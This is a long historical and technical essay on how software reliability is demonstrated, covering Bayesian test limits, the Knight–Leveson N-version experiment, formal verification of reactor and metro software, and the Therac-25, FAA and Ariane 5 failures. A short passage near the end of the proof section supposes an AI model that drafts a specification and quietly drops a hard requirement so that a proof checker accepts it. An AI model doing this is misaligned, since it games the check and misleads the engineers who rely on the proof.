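Littlewood and Strigini preferred to ask how likely a program is to run for another t hours without failing if it has already run for T hours without a failure. This question is more direct than the one behind the test-time formula.

Answering this takes Bayesian statistics, which starts with an observer's prior beliefs about the failure rate and revises them in the light of the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini described the prior beliefs with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After T hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

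((b + T) / (b + T + t))^a

Setting a to 1 and b to nearly 0 represents an observer who knows almost nothing beforehand. The formula then reduces to T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 1 per cent chance of failing on its next ten-hour flight. For the program to have even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen it do so for a billion hours.

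How to represent ignorance is debatable. Setting a to one half, another common choice, gives a 71 per cent chance instead of 50. But the paper's point was that feasible tests fall short of the target by several orders of magnitude, and no such adjustment closes that gap.

Strong prior beliefs could close the gap, but then nearly all the confidence would come from those beliefs and very little from the testing. In one of the paper's examples, the customer wants a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but the testers can run it for only 1,000. To conclude that the program meets this target, an observer essentially has to believe it does before the test starts. The example puts numbers on Parnas's argument about SDI, that use builds trust in software only in proportion to the amount of use.

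### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

If nobody can test one program thoroughly enough, several moderately reliable programs might be more reliable together. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, the programs all run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was its leading advocate.

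An example from Butler and Finelli shows the attraction. Three programs each fail once in a million runs, and each runs once a second. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹², or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testers could check each program's one-in-a-million figure in under two months, and independence would then let them calculate a system failure rate too low to confirm by testing. Without independence, the system's failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred per hour.

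Leveson and John Knight tested the assumption of independence, as they reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The experiment went as follows:

1. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. It came from an aerospace company and had already been through one experiment, which had exposed its ambiguities. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.
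2. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. They could choose their own methods and consult any books they liked.
3. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them.
4. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust. Each run produced 241 results, and one wrong result counted as a failure. By their estimate, the million inputs were equivalent to about 20 years of operation.

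Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 shared failures. The statistic comparing this excess with chance variation was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence.

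The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Shared mistakes turned up across both universities, 3,000 miles apart, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

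Similar mistakes only partly explain why programs fail together. Another reason, which Littlewood had worked out with Douglas Miller and which Littlewood and Strigini describe, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but in this example they do so once in 10,000, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

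### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment in papers and talks. Knight and Leveson answered the criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics said that students working by casual methods had produced poor programs, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, much less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. The students had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests, which only checked that a program was fit to take part. More acceptance tests might have removed the faults that the experiment was meant to study.

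Another objection was that the problem was too small to allow much variety. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA study. Knight and Leveson answered that both problems were small by industrial standards, and that UCLA's specification was long because it told programmers which algorithms to use, which would make the programs more alike.

The UCLA group also claimed a different result. Of the 82 faults its programmers had removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But different faults can still make programs fail at the same moment, and a voting system breaks down when that happens. Nobody at UCLA seems to have tested whether the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in a NASA study that did test this, using 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs. That study also rejected independence.

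The critics had no positive evidence of independence, which anyone who multiplies failure rates together needs. They were right that one small program written by students cannot settle how industrial software behaves, but Knight and Leveson had already said so in 1986. Experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs, but Butler and Finelli showed why they cannot prove it for the very reliable programs that the most critical systems need. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, and fail together once in 10 million hours. If they were independent, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer than that. Yet a 100-year test would most likely produce no joint failures, so the programs would appear to be independent.

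### What separately written versions still buy

In the 1986 experiment, single programs failed on about 0.0007 of inputs, while groups of three with majority voting failed on about 0.00004, roughly 17 times less often. The NASA study found a thirtyfold improvement. These gains are useful, but the failure rates of the 27 programs imply that groups of three would have failed on only about 0.000001 of inputs if the programs had failed independently. Writing three programs also costs about three times as much as writing one. Knight and Leveson noted that almost nobody had compared this approach with spending the money on better testing or formal verification.

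Separate versions of a program are easier to justify where the system can stop safely. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If the programs disagreed for long enough, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs' outputs differed. The second program then only has to reveal that something is wrong, as the Shuttle's backup software did before the first launch. Both programs can still make the same mistake, which comparing them would not detect.

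Cost was long the main practical objection to N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Lower cost does not reduce shared mistakes, and programs from a single model could easily share more of them than programs written by 27 students.

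### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers rarely have to rely on tests alone. They know who wrote the program and how it was written, and they may have proofs about parts of it. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much reliability this other evidence could demonstrate.

A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about the next project. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next project will fail. The formula assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody had a good measure of similarity between programs.

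Proofs can contain errors, although the authors expected better techniques to reduce them. Their more basic objection was that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but they judged the improvement not dramatic. They recommended simple designs, small steps from one product to the next, and separate safety functions, so that no complex program would need ultra-high reliability that nobody could demonstrate.

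Littlewood and John Rushby later found a way to support stronger reliability claims with such a separation, as *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. A complex program A works beside a program B so simple that it may contain no faults at all, and either can bring the system to safety. If A fails on one demand in 1,000, and the chance that B contains any fault is one in 100, then the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect, unlike whether it fails, does not depend on the input. The assessor still has to justify the one in 100, and an error in the shared requirements could undermine both estimates.

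Choosing prior beliefs remains difficult. An expert may be able to defend one statement, such as 90 per cent confidence that a program has no faults, but not the complete prior distribution that Bayesian statistics requires. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked on how to make cautious claims from such partial beliefs. The approach became known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion.

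Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for predicting whether software will survive future demands. Their formula becomes very simple if the assessor states only a probability q that the program has no faults. After any number of demands without failure, the chance of surviving the same number again is at least

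2√q / (1 + √q)

This is about 97 per cent when q is 0.9 and about 83 per cent when q is 0.5. The worst prior assigns all the remaining probability to a failure rate low enough for the program to have passed the test by luck, but high enough to make failure a danger over the next period of the same length.

This is much better than even odds, and prior confidence that the program is faultless also shortens the test. With q at 0.9, the test needed to bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to 10⁻⁹ falls from a billion hours to about 40 million. That is still some 4,500 years for a single copy, and somebody has to justify the 90 per cent. That figure may be reasonable for a small program with a thorough proof, but it would be hard to defend for a large one.

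The method is also conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated. Salako and Muhammad's solution still assumes that each demand succeeds or fails independently of the others. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. For example, a fault triggered only by ice on a sensor may cause no failures all summer and then several in one week.

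## Mathematical checking of reactor and train software, 1987–1998

Formal verification seemed to offer a way to avoid tests lasting thousands of years, because a proof can cover every input a program could receive, while a test checks one input at a time. Engineers tried it on the emergency shutdown systems of the Darlington reactors in Ontario, the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in England, and the driverless trains of Paris Métro line 14. At both nuclear stations they checked existing programs, but in Paris they wrote the program and its proof together, which turned out to be much easier.

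### Why Darlington's regulator wanted more than tests

Each of the four reactors at Darlington, east of Toronto, has two systems for stopping the chain reaction in an emergency. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Each system has three channels of sensors and computers, and it trips (shuts the reactor down) if two of the three channels send a trip signal. The two systems have separate sensors, different computers and programs written in different languages.

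These were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to use software to decide when to trip the reactor, according to Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*. The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had never evaluated such a system. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reconstructs the events from interviews with the Board and the utility, Ontario Hydro. In 1982 the Board told Hydro that it had no objection in principle if the systems stayed as simple as earlier ones. Hydro expected computers to save it about C$1 million. But in 1985 the Board's auditors found that the developers sometimes ignored their own plan and had started coding before they issued the specification. By 1987 the Board could not tell from the documents whether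 the software met its requirements.

Hydro had tested the software extensively, with at least one test for each statement in the functional specification. The reliability target was modest, since each system could be unavailable for up to a thousandth of the time. If that is treated as one failure in 1,000 demands, about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure would show with 99 per cent confidence that a system met the target. It was harder to know the right answer to each test, because the specification was ambiguous. Staff also processed the results by hand, and they were several months behind when Parnas visited the station. He asked to see the results of one test and found a discrepancy.

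The Board had hired Parnas in 1987, two years after he left the SDI panel. He concluded that nobody could review the software properly and recommended rewriting it with information hiding, a design method that keeps each decision likely to change inside a single module. Hydro refused. Its developers had copied the logic of a proven hardware system at another station, and they thought a rewrite would lose the confidence they had gained from testing. Experts in four other countries advised the Board that the problem might be serious, and Hydro's internal review found in November 1988 that the software fell short of its original design standards. By then a rewrite would have delayed the station badly. In January 1989 Parnas proposed a way to check the existing code instead.

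### Comparing two sets of tables

Wassyng and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Engineers rewrote the requirements as tables that gave the correct output for every combination of inputs.
2. A team of analysts read the code and wrote a similar table for each subprogram. These tables left out the program's intermediate steps and related its outputs directly to its inputs.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and analysed every difference.
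4. The engineers presented the results to the Board at a meeting that an independent consultant chaired.

For an invented example, suppose that the system must trip when the coolant pressure reaches 10.5 megapascals and must keep the trip signal on until the pressure falls below 10.3. The gap between the two numbers stops the signal from flickering. The programmer writes: if the pressure is above 10.5, turn the signal on; otherwise, if it is below 10.3, turn it off. The analysts get this:

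| Pressure (MPa) | Signal was off: required | Signal was off: code | Signal was on: required | Signal was on: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10.3 | off | off | off | off |
| 10.3 up to, but not including, 10.5 | off | off | on | on |
| Exactly 10.5 | **on** | **off** | on | on |
| Above 10.5 | on | on | on | on |

The rows cover every possible pressure once, so the analysts know they have not forgotten a case. The code is wrong only at exactly 10.5 with the signal off, and a tester who tried 10.4 and 10.6 would have missed the error. Such an error may not matter, because the pressure would probably rise past 10.5 a moment later. At Darlington, Hydro's safety specialists judged each discrepancy, and programmers changed the code only where the discrepancy could affect safety.

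The real tables were much larger. *Parnas Tables*, by Bill Kelly, a retired engineer from the utility who had worked on the tables, shows a subroutine with 34 executable lines whose tables would fill about 21 pages. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 thick binders. Yet the programs were small. Published accounts give the rod system 7,000 lines of Fortran, but most lines in its files were comments, and Hydro later counted 1,362 executable lines of Fortran and 1,185 of assembly language. The engineers did the comparisons by hand and used spreadsheets to draw the tables. Richard Taylor, who checked the results for the Board, ended up rewriting many of the proofs himself.

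The Board licensed the first reactor for 1 per cent power in November 1989 and for full power in February 1990.

### What the checking cost and found

Craigen and colleagues put the labour at 35 person-years and the cost of the shutdown computers at C$16 million, a quarter of which went on verification. Kelly estimated that the verification cost at least C$18 million and later wrote of "upwards of 30M$". His lower figure is probably too high, because it appears to assume 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year, whereas the survey found at most 25 to 30 people working at one time.

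The delay cost more. The survey estimates that problems with the shutdown software held up the licence for at least two or three months, and perhaps a year, at C$20 million a month in interest. Even two or three months would have cost C$40 million to C$60 million. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings were also delaying the station, so the software may not account for the whole cost.

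The two sides never agreed on what the review had achieved. Parnas said it found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. His lecture slides from the University of Limerick (2005) mention 218 discrepancies at a nuclear plant, almost certainly Darlington, after six years of careful testing. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements tables for the rod system, valued the tables but thought the proofs added little except to convince the Board. Kelly went further and said the money spent had not increased safety. He complained that the proofs did not cover the operating-system kernel, the compiler or the timing of the program.

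The error that Parnas described is hard to reconcile with Kelly's verdict, although most of the discrepancies were evidently harmless. Leveson, a consultant to Hydro, recommended a fault-tree analysis, which starts from a dangerous outcome and works backwards to find code that could cause it. The analysis found no such code but led to 42 changes. It checked directly for dangerous behaviour, while the tables could show only whether the code and the requirements agreed.

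Much of the cost came from checking a finished program that nobody had designed to be checked. In its licence letter, the Board called the software acceptable "for the present" but told Hydro to redesign it. For the new version, the developers wrote mathematical requirements from the start and divided the proof into two smaller steps, from requirements to design and from design to code. Lawford and Wassyng report that a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct and check proofs, verified most of the functional requirements. The regulator waited until development had finished to choose which part of the software to audit, so the developers could not prepare that part specially.

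### Sizewell B and the value of a simple backup

Sizewell B was the first British nuclear power station with a computer-based system as its first line of protection. Wilson's slides in *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* show the system's four parallel channels, which monitor neutron levels, power and control rod positions, among other things. The system shuts the reactor down if two of the four channels vote to do so. Westinghouse supplied the software, and the station's operator, Nuclear Electric, had to convince the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate that it was safe.

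*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes how Nuclear Electric had analysts examine the finished code with MALPAS, a set of static-analysis tools. MALPAS turns code into mathematical expressions, which analysts compare with the specification. The Darlington teams compared tables in much the same way, but here a computer did more of the algebra. Nuclear Electric's engineers also worked on showing that the program stored in the memory chips matched the source code. The compiler could have introduced an error in translation, which was one of the gaps Kelly complained about in Ontario.

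None of this checking produced a failure rate. Analysts can say how thoroughly they searched for errors, but no accepted formula converts that into a number of failures per demand. The dispute was therefore partly about what reliability anyone could honestly claim. British guidelines capped such claims at one failure in 10,000 demands. UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling the House of Commons that the inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates the industry, still describes computer-based safety systems as not amenable to traditional reliability assessment. It asks for a case-by-case demonstration where reliability data are unavailable.

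Sizewell B also had a secondary protection system that did not use computers, so the operator did not need to claim as much reliability for the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two systems together may fail to shut the reactor down at most once in 10 million demands. Under the guidelines, no computer-based system could have met that target by itself. But if the secondary system fails once in 10,000 demands, the primary system can fail as often as once in 1,000, since 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 is one in 10 million. Testing can demonstrate a failure rate of one in 1,000 in a tenth of the time needed for one in 10,000.

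Multiplying again assumes that the failures are independent. This is more plausible here than for the 27 student programs, because a backup without software cannot share a programming mistake. But both systems could still be based on the same misunderstanding of how the reactor behaves. British regulators kept raising this concern, and for the later UK EPR reactor design, ONR required the designers to justify the reliability they claimed for the protection systems, both separately and in combination.

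### The B method on Paris Métro line 14

Line 14 opened in October 1998 with no drivers, so the software had to keep the trains apart. Matra Transport developed the safety-critical part with the B method, in which engineers start with an abstract specification and turn it into code in steps, proving each step. A simplified specification might divide the track into blocks and allow only one train in each block at a time.

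1. They write an abstract specification. Its only variable, pos(t), is the block that train t occupies. It also has an invariant, a condition that must always be true: for any two different trains t and u, pos(t) ≠ pos(u). An operation called move(t, b) sends train t to block b, and is allowed only if b is empty.
2. They prove that the invariant is true at the start and that move preserves it. The other trains stay where they were and none of them was in b, so train t cannot end up sharing a block.
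3. They refine the specification into something closer to a program. Searching through every train is slow, so a designer adds a table, occ, that records whether each block is occupied. A linking condition connects the two descriptions: occ(b) is true exactly when pos(t) = b for some train t.
4. They prove that the refined operation matches the abstract one. It now checks that occ(b) is false, marks b as occupied and marks the train's old block as empty. If the designer forgets to clear the old block, the linking condition becomes false and the proof fails.
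5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until only simple instructions are left, which a tool translates into the programming language Ada.

*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), by the makers of the main B tool, gives over 110,000 lines of B and 86,000 lines of Ada for line 14. Another published count is 87,000 lines of Ada and 29,000 lemmas (separate statements to prove), or about one lemma for every three lines of Ada. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* reports that the two programs for an airport shuttle that opened in Paris in 2007 contained 236,525 lines of safety-critical Ada and needed 74,867 proofs, again about one for every three lines. The number of proofs seems to have grown in proportion to the code.

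The number of proofs is a poor measure of difficulty, because software can do most of them by itself. On one large B project, it completed 83 per cent of 23,000 proofs, which left about 3,900 that needed a person's guidance.

Matra dropped unit tests of the proven modules because the proofs already showed that each module matched its specification. It kept functional tests, integration tests and trials on the line itself. According to the toolmakers, no errors appeared in the proven software during these tests or its first nine years of service. Version 1.0 was still running in 2007. The toolmakers have an obvious interest in this result, and it covers only the safety-critical software. By Littlewood and Strigini's reckoning, nine years without a failure would by itself justify only even odds of nine more, but the proofs are a reason to expect better.

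### What a proof leaves open

If 10.5 megapascals is the wrong pressure at which to trip a reactor, the reactor can be damaged even if the code matches the requirements perfectly, so someone still has to know what the plant needs. Writing requirements mathematically does help people notice gaps. Taylor found that the Darlington tables required people to settle points that the English text had left vague.

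Proofs also rest on assumptions about equipment and surroundings. In the train example, the invariant protects passengers only if the sensors report the right block and the blocks in the program match the track. When Siemens used the B method to build a metro in San Juan, it had to check separately that the proof's assumptions about the rail network were true. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* reports that the original tool ran out of memory on about 80 of these assumptions, and describes the successful use of another tool. If the operator changes the track, someone has to repeat the checks, even though the program is the same.

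The tools can be wrong too. On the large B project mentioned above, engineers added about 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover, and had to prove 15 per cent of them by hand. One false rule could let the prover accept a false lemma. Wassyng and colleagues advise that a proof from an unverified theorem prover needs other supporting evidence, which is a good reason to keep some tests.

### Hoare's question

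Most software had no such proofs, but it worked fairly well. Tony Hoare, who had helped found the study of program proofs in the 1960s, asked why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). In the 1970s many researchers had expected errors to limit the size of programs, because professionals typically left between one and ten errors per thousand lines. By 1996, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code. Hoare cited a count by the researcher Mackenzie, in which software errors accounted for only about ten of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. The count depends on how investigators classify deaths, but it was far below what the pessimists had feared.

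Hoare answered that programmers had adopted the habits of other engineers. Managers required reviews before each stage of a project could continue. When a test failed, good organisations corrected their methods as well as the program, as the Shuttle group did.

Debugging worked better than it should have because errors vary so much in how often they cause trouble. Hoare compared them to mosquitoes, of which a few bite immediately and most hardly ever bite. People use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways, so correcting the errors on the most-used paths removes most failures. He considered a large system in which users report 100 new errors a year, each so rare that it might not recur for 5,000 years. The system would contain about 500,000 such errors, and correcting 100 a year would remove only a fifth of them in 1,000 years, but users would hardly notice the rest.

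Programmers also over-engineered their software by checking for conditions that should never arise, ignoring suspicious messages and restarting systems that malfunctioned. Programs that looked for bad records and reset them could extend the time between crashes from hours to months. Finally, Hoare argued that research on proof had helped indirectly, by showing which ways of structuring a program were easiest to reason about. Programmers had adopted these structures without writing the proofs.

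This explains the reliability of telephone exchanges better than that of reactor shutdown systems. A shutdown program matters most in conditions that seldom occur, so ordinary use gives few chances to find the errors that could kill. Hoare remarked that resetting records, which telephone callers would not notice, could hardly be recommended for air traffic control. He thought proof was most useful for the parts of large systems that tests cover poorly, such as recovering from partial failure and coordinating tasks that run at the same time. Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, observed that people could still ask Hoare's question more than 20 years later, because programs had grown much larger and formal methods had not become common.

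### How far proof has scaled

Researchers have since closed some of the gaps that Kelly complained about. CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute INRIA, comes with a proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program does. The proof did not originally cover every part of the compiler, and when outside testers ran random programs through it, the errors they found were in the unproved parts. seL4 is an operating-system kernel whose developers completed a proof of its C code in 2009. The proof covered roughly 9,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, but it assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some assembly code were correct.

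Industry mostly uses proof selectively. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis report in *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice* that the car industry's safety standard recommends formal verification for its two strictest levels but does not strictly require it. They add that Facebook automatically checks its mobile apps for common errors such as misuse of memory, which takes much less work than proving a whole program correct. Nuclear engineers have kept to fuller proofs. Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* describes a plan to use MALPAS for its largest formal proof so far, on Britain's next reactors.

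In 2025 and 2026 people increasingly used AI models to write proofs, which could reduce the labour that made Darlington and seL4 expensive. A small proof checker can reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so engineers do not have to trust the model. But the checker cannot establish that the theorem is the one they needed. A model that also drafts the specification could make the proof easier by leaving out a difficult requirement, and the checker would still accept it.

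## Four projects whose software assurance failed, 1981–2019

Most of the projects described so far produced working software, which can make their methods look more reliable than they were. The Shuttle's builders reviewed everything, but so did the builders of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up within a minute of launch because of a software fault. Including Ariane 5 and three other projects that went wrong allows a fairer judgement of which methods help.

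### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), belonged to the Canadian government, and another AECL division wrote reactor shutdown software. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died from their injuries, including one who already had terminal cancer.

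*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. There was never an official investigation, and Leveson and Turner could not obtain AECL's records of how it developed the software, so they inferred the development process from letters and testimony.

Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, could work without a computer. Mechanical interlocks and separate circuits kept them safe, and the software only made them more convenient. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for many safety functions and left out much of the protective hardware. One programmer wrote the code over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL wrote little documentation and mostly tested the complete machine rather than its individual parts.

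AECL's quality assurance manager told hospitals that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would have shown, with 99 per cent confidence, only that the software failed less often than about once in 590 hours. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors, yet it gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the figure.

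Two of the overdoses happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986:

1. Most treatments used X-rays, so an experienced operator typed "x" out of habit when the prescription called for electrons. She then moved to the bottom of the form, and the program recorded that she had finished.
2. The program began to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds she went back, changed the "x" to an "e" and returned to the bottom. The program looked for changes only while it set the first magnet, so it missed hers.
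4. Another part of the program did register the change and moved a turntable to the position for electrons. This took the X-ray target and filter out of the beam's path.
5. An X-ray treatment needs a beam about 100 times stronger than an electron treatment, because the filter absorbs so much of it. The machine fired at roughly that strength with no filter in the way.
6. The beam overwhelmed the radiation detectors, which then gave a low reading. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and an underdose. In the first accident the operator pressed a key to continue, as she often did after minor faults, and the machine fired again.

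A different error caused the last accident, at Yakima in Washington state. While the machine was getting ready, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The accident occurred because the operator gave the set-up command at that moment.

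The Therac-20 also contained the error behind the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, students who edited prescriptions in unusual ways blew the machine's fuses up to three times a week. Its protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. This is good evidence that the error was fatal on the Therac-25 because that machine lacked those circuits.

AECL also dismissed several warnings. After the first accident, a hospital physicist in Georgia asked whether the machine could fire a beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switch and claimed safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima later said this claim was one reason they did not suspect the machine after the first overdose there. AECL told them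 that an overdose was impossible and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

Fritz Hager, the Tyler physicist, reproduced the fault with the operator's help. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them to type quickly.

In September 1985 a consultant to the Ontario clinic recommended adding a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not agree to fit it until after the sixth accident. To sell the machine in the US, AECL had only had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was substantially equivalent to an existing product. The FDA later sent AECL's plan for corrections back several times. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the new hardware and software safeguards would prevent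 another catastrophe.

### Air traffic control and the 99.999 per cent target

The Advanced Automation System was supposed to replace the computers and workstations in American control towers and air traffic control centres. *FAA's Advanced Automation System*, an early statement by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), put the cost at $3.2 billion. The FAA paid IBM and Hughes to produce competing designs and gave IBM the main contract in July 1988.

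The estimate was $4.3 billion by then and rose to $5.9 billion in late 1993. In March 1994 an FAA task force predicted a final cost of $6.5 billion to $7.3 billion. The most important component, new workstations for controllers who guide aircraft between airports, was on course to be more than four years late. *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), the GAO's testimony to Congress, attributed these problems to an overambitious plan, weak oversight of IBM and unsettled requirements.

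The FAA took years to decide matters such as how to display flight details on controllers' screens. According to SEBoK's *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, an entry in an online systems engineering reference, more than 500 requirements for the workstations changed in 1990, and IBM had to rewrite 150,000 lines of code at a cost of $242 million. The whole system had been designed to support a plan to merge over 230 facilities into 23, but the FAA dropped most of that plan in 1993.

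The workstations' availability requirement did not change. *Requirements and Qualities* gives it as 99.999 per cent, or about five minutes out of service a year, not counting failures that the system recovered from within ten seconds. The system also had to keep running while engineers upgraded its software. In 1994 the FAA had still not decided how to achieve this, and the proposed solutions would have cost about $350 million.

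IBM's tests were much too short to show that the system met the target. In one test, the software ran on 62 consoles for 49 hours, almost twice as long as the FAA had asked, but the contract called for 210 consoles to run continuously. A system that went down for an hour once a month on average would miss the target by a factor of more than 100, but would still get through a 49-hour test without failing more than nine times in ten.

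The IBM unit responsible, Federal Systems, had also written the Shuttle's software, so a lack of skill at IBM does not fully explain the failure. NASA had supervised the Shuttle work closely and sent every proposed change to a single board. In 1992 a government review found the FAA's monitoring of the air traffic software inadequate, and the FAA responded by adding two people to the office responsible. It did not name three officials to settle disputed requirements until 1993. The comparison is imperfect, because the air traffic system had to serve many more users in many more places.

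Much of the software work was done under cost-plus-incentive contracts, so the FAA paid more when it ran late. Bell Laboratories had rejected this type of contract for Safeguard's software because nobody could state the requirements precisely at the start. Some advocates of an independent air traffic control corporation instead blamed inadequate funding and federal purchasing rules. Li disagreed, noting that Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested.

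No passengers were harmed, because the FAA had not put the new workstations into service. In March 1994 IBM listed almost 2,100 open problems in their software, so IBM's checks were at least finding faults before controllers depended on the system. But the FAA planned to accept the first version before anyone had tested some critical functions, and Li urged it to wait. The FAA then restructured the programme, but the GAO reported that the software was still unstable in March 1995.

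### Ariane 5 and the software from Ariane 4

The European Space Agency had delegated management of Ariane 5 to the French space agency, CNES. The rocket first flew on 4 June 1996 and used almost the same inertial reference system as Ariane 4, a unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. It carried two of them, with identical hardware and software, in case one broke down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) sets out what happened:

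1. Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that engineers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but it stayed in the software because the two rockets were meant to have as much in common as possible.
2. The function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.
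3. The program converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent very large values, to a signed 16-bit integer, whose largest value is 32,767.
4. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, the number exceeded that limit. The conversion failed, and there was no code to handle the error.
5. The specification required the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit did the same, for the same reason.
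6. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart, and its self-destruct system fired.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail and had identified seven variables at risk. Protecting all seven might have taken the computer over its workload limit of 80 per cent, so they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the bias on Ariane 4, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

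The supplier therefore built what the specification called for, and tests against that specification could not reveal the problem. A proof that no conversion could fail would have needed an upper limit on the horizontal bias, and would have been no more reliable than the assumption behind that limit.

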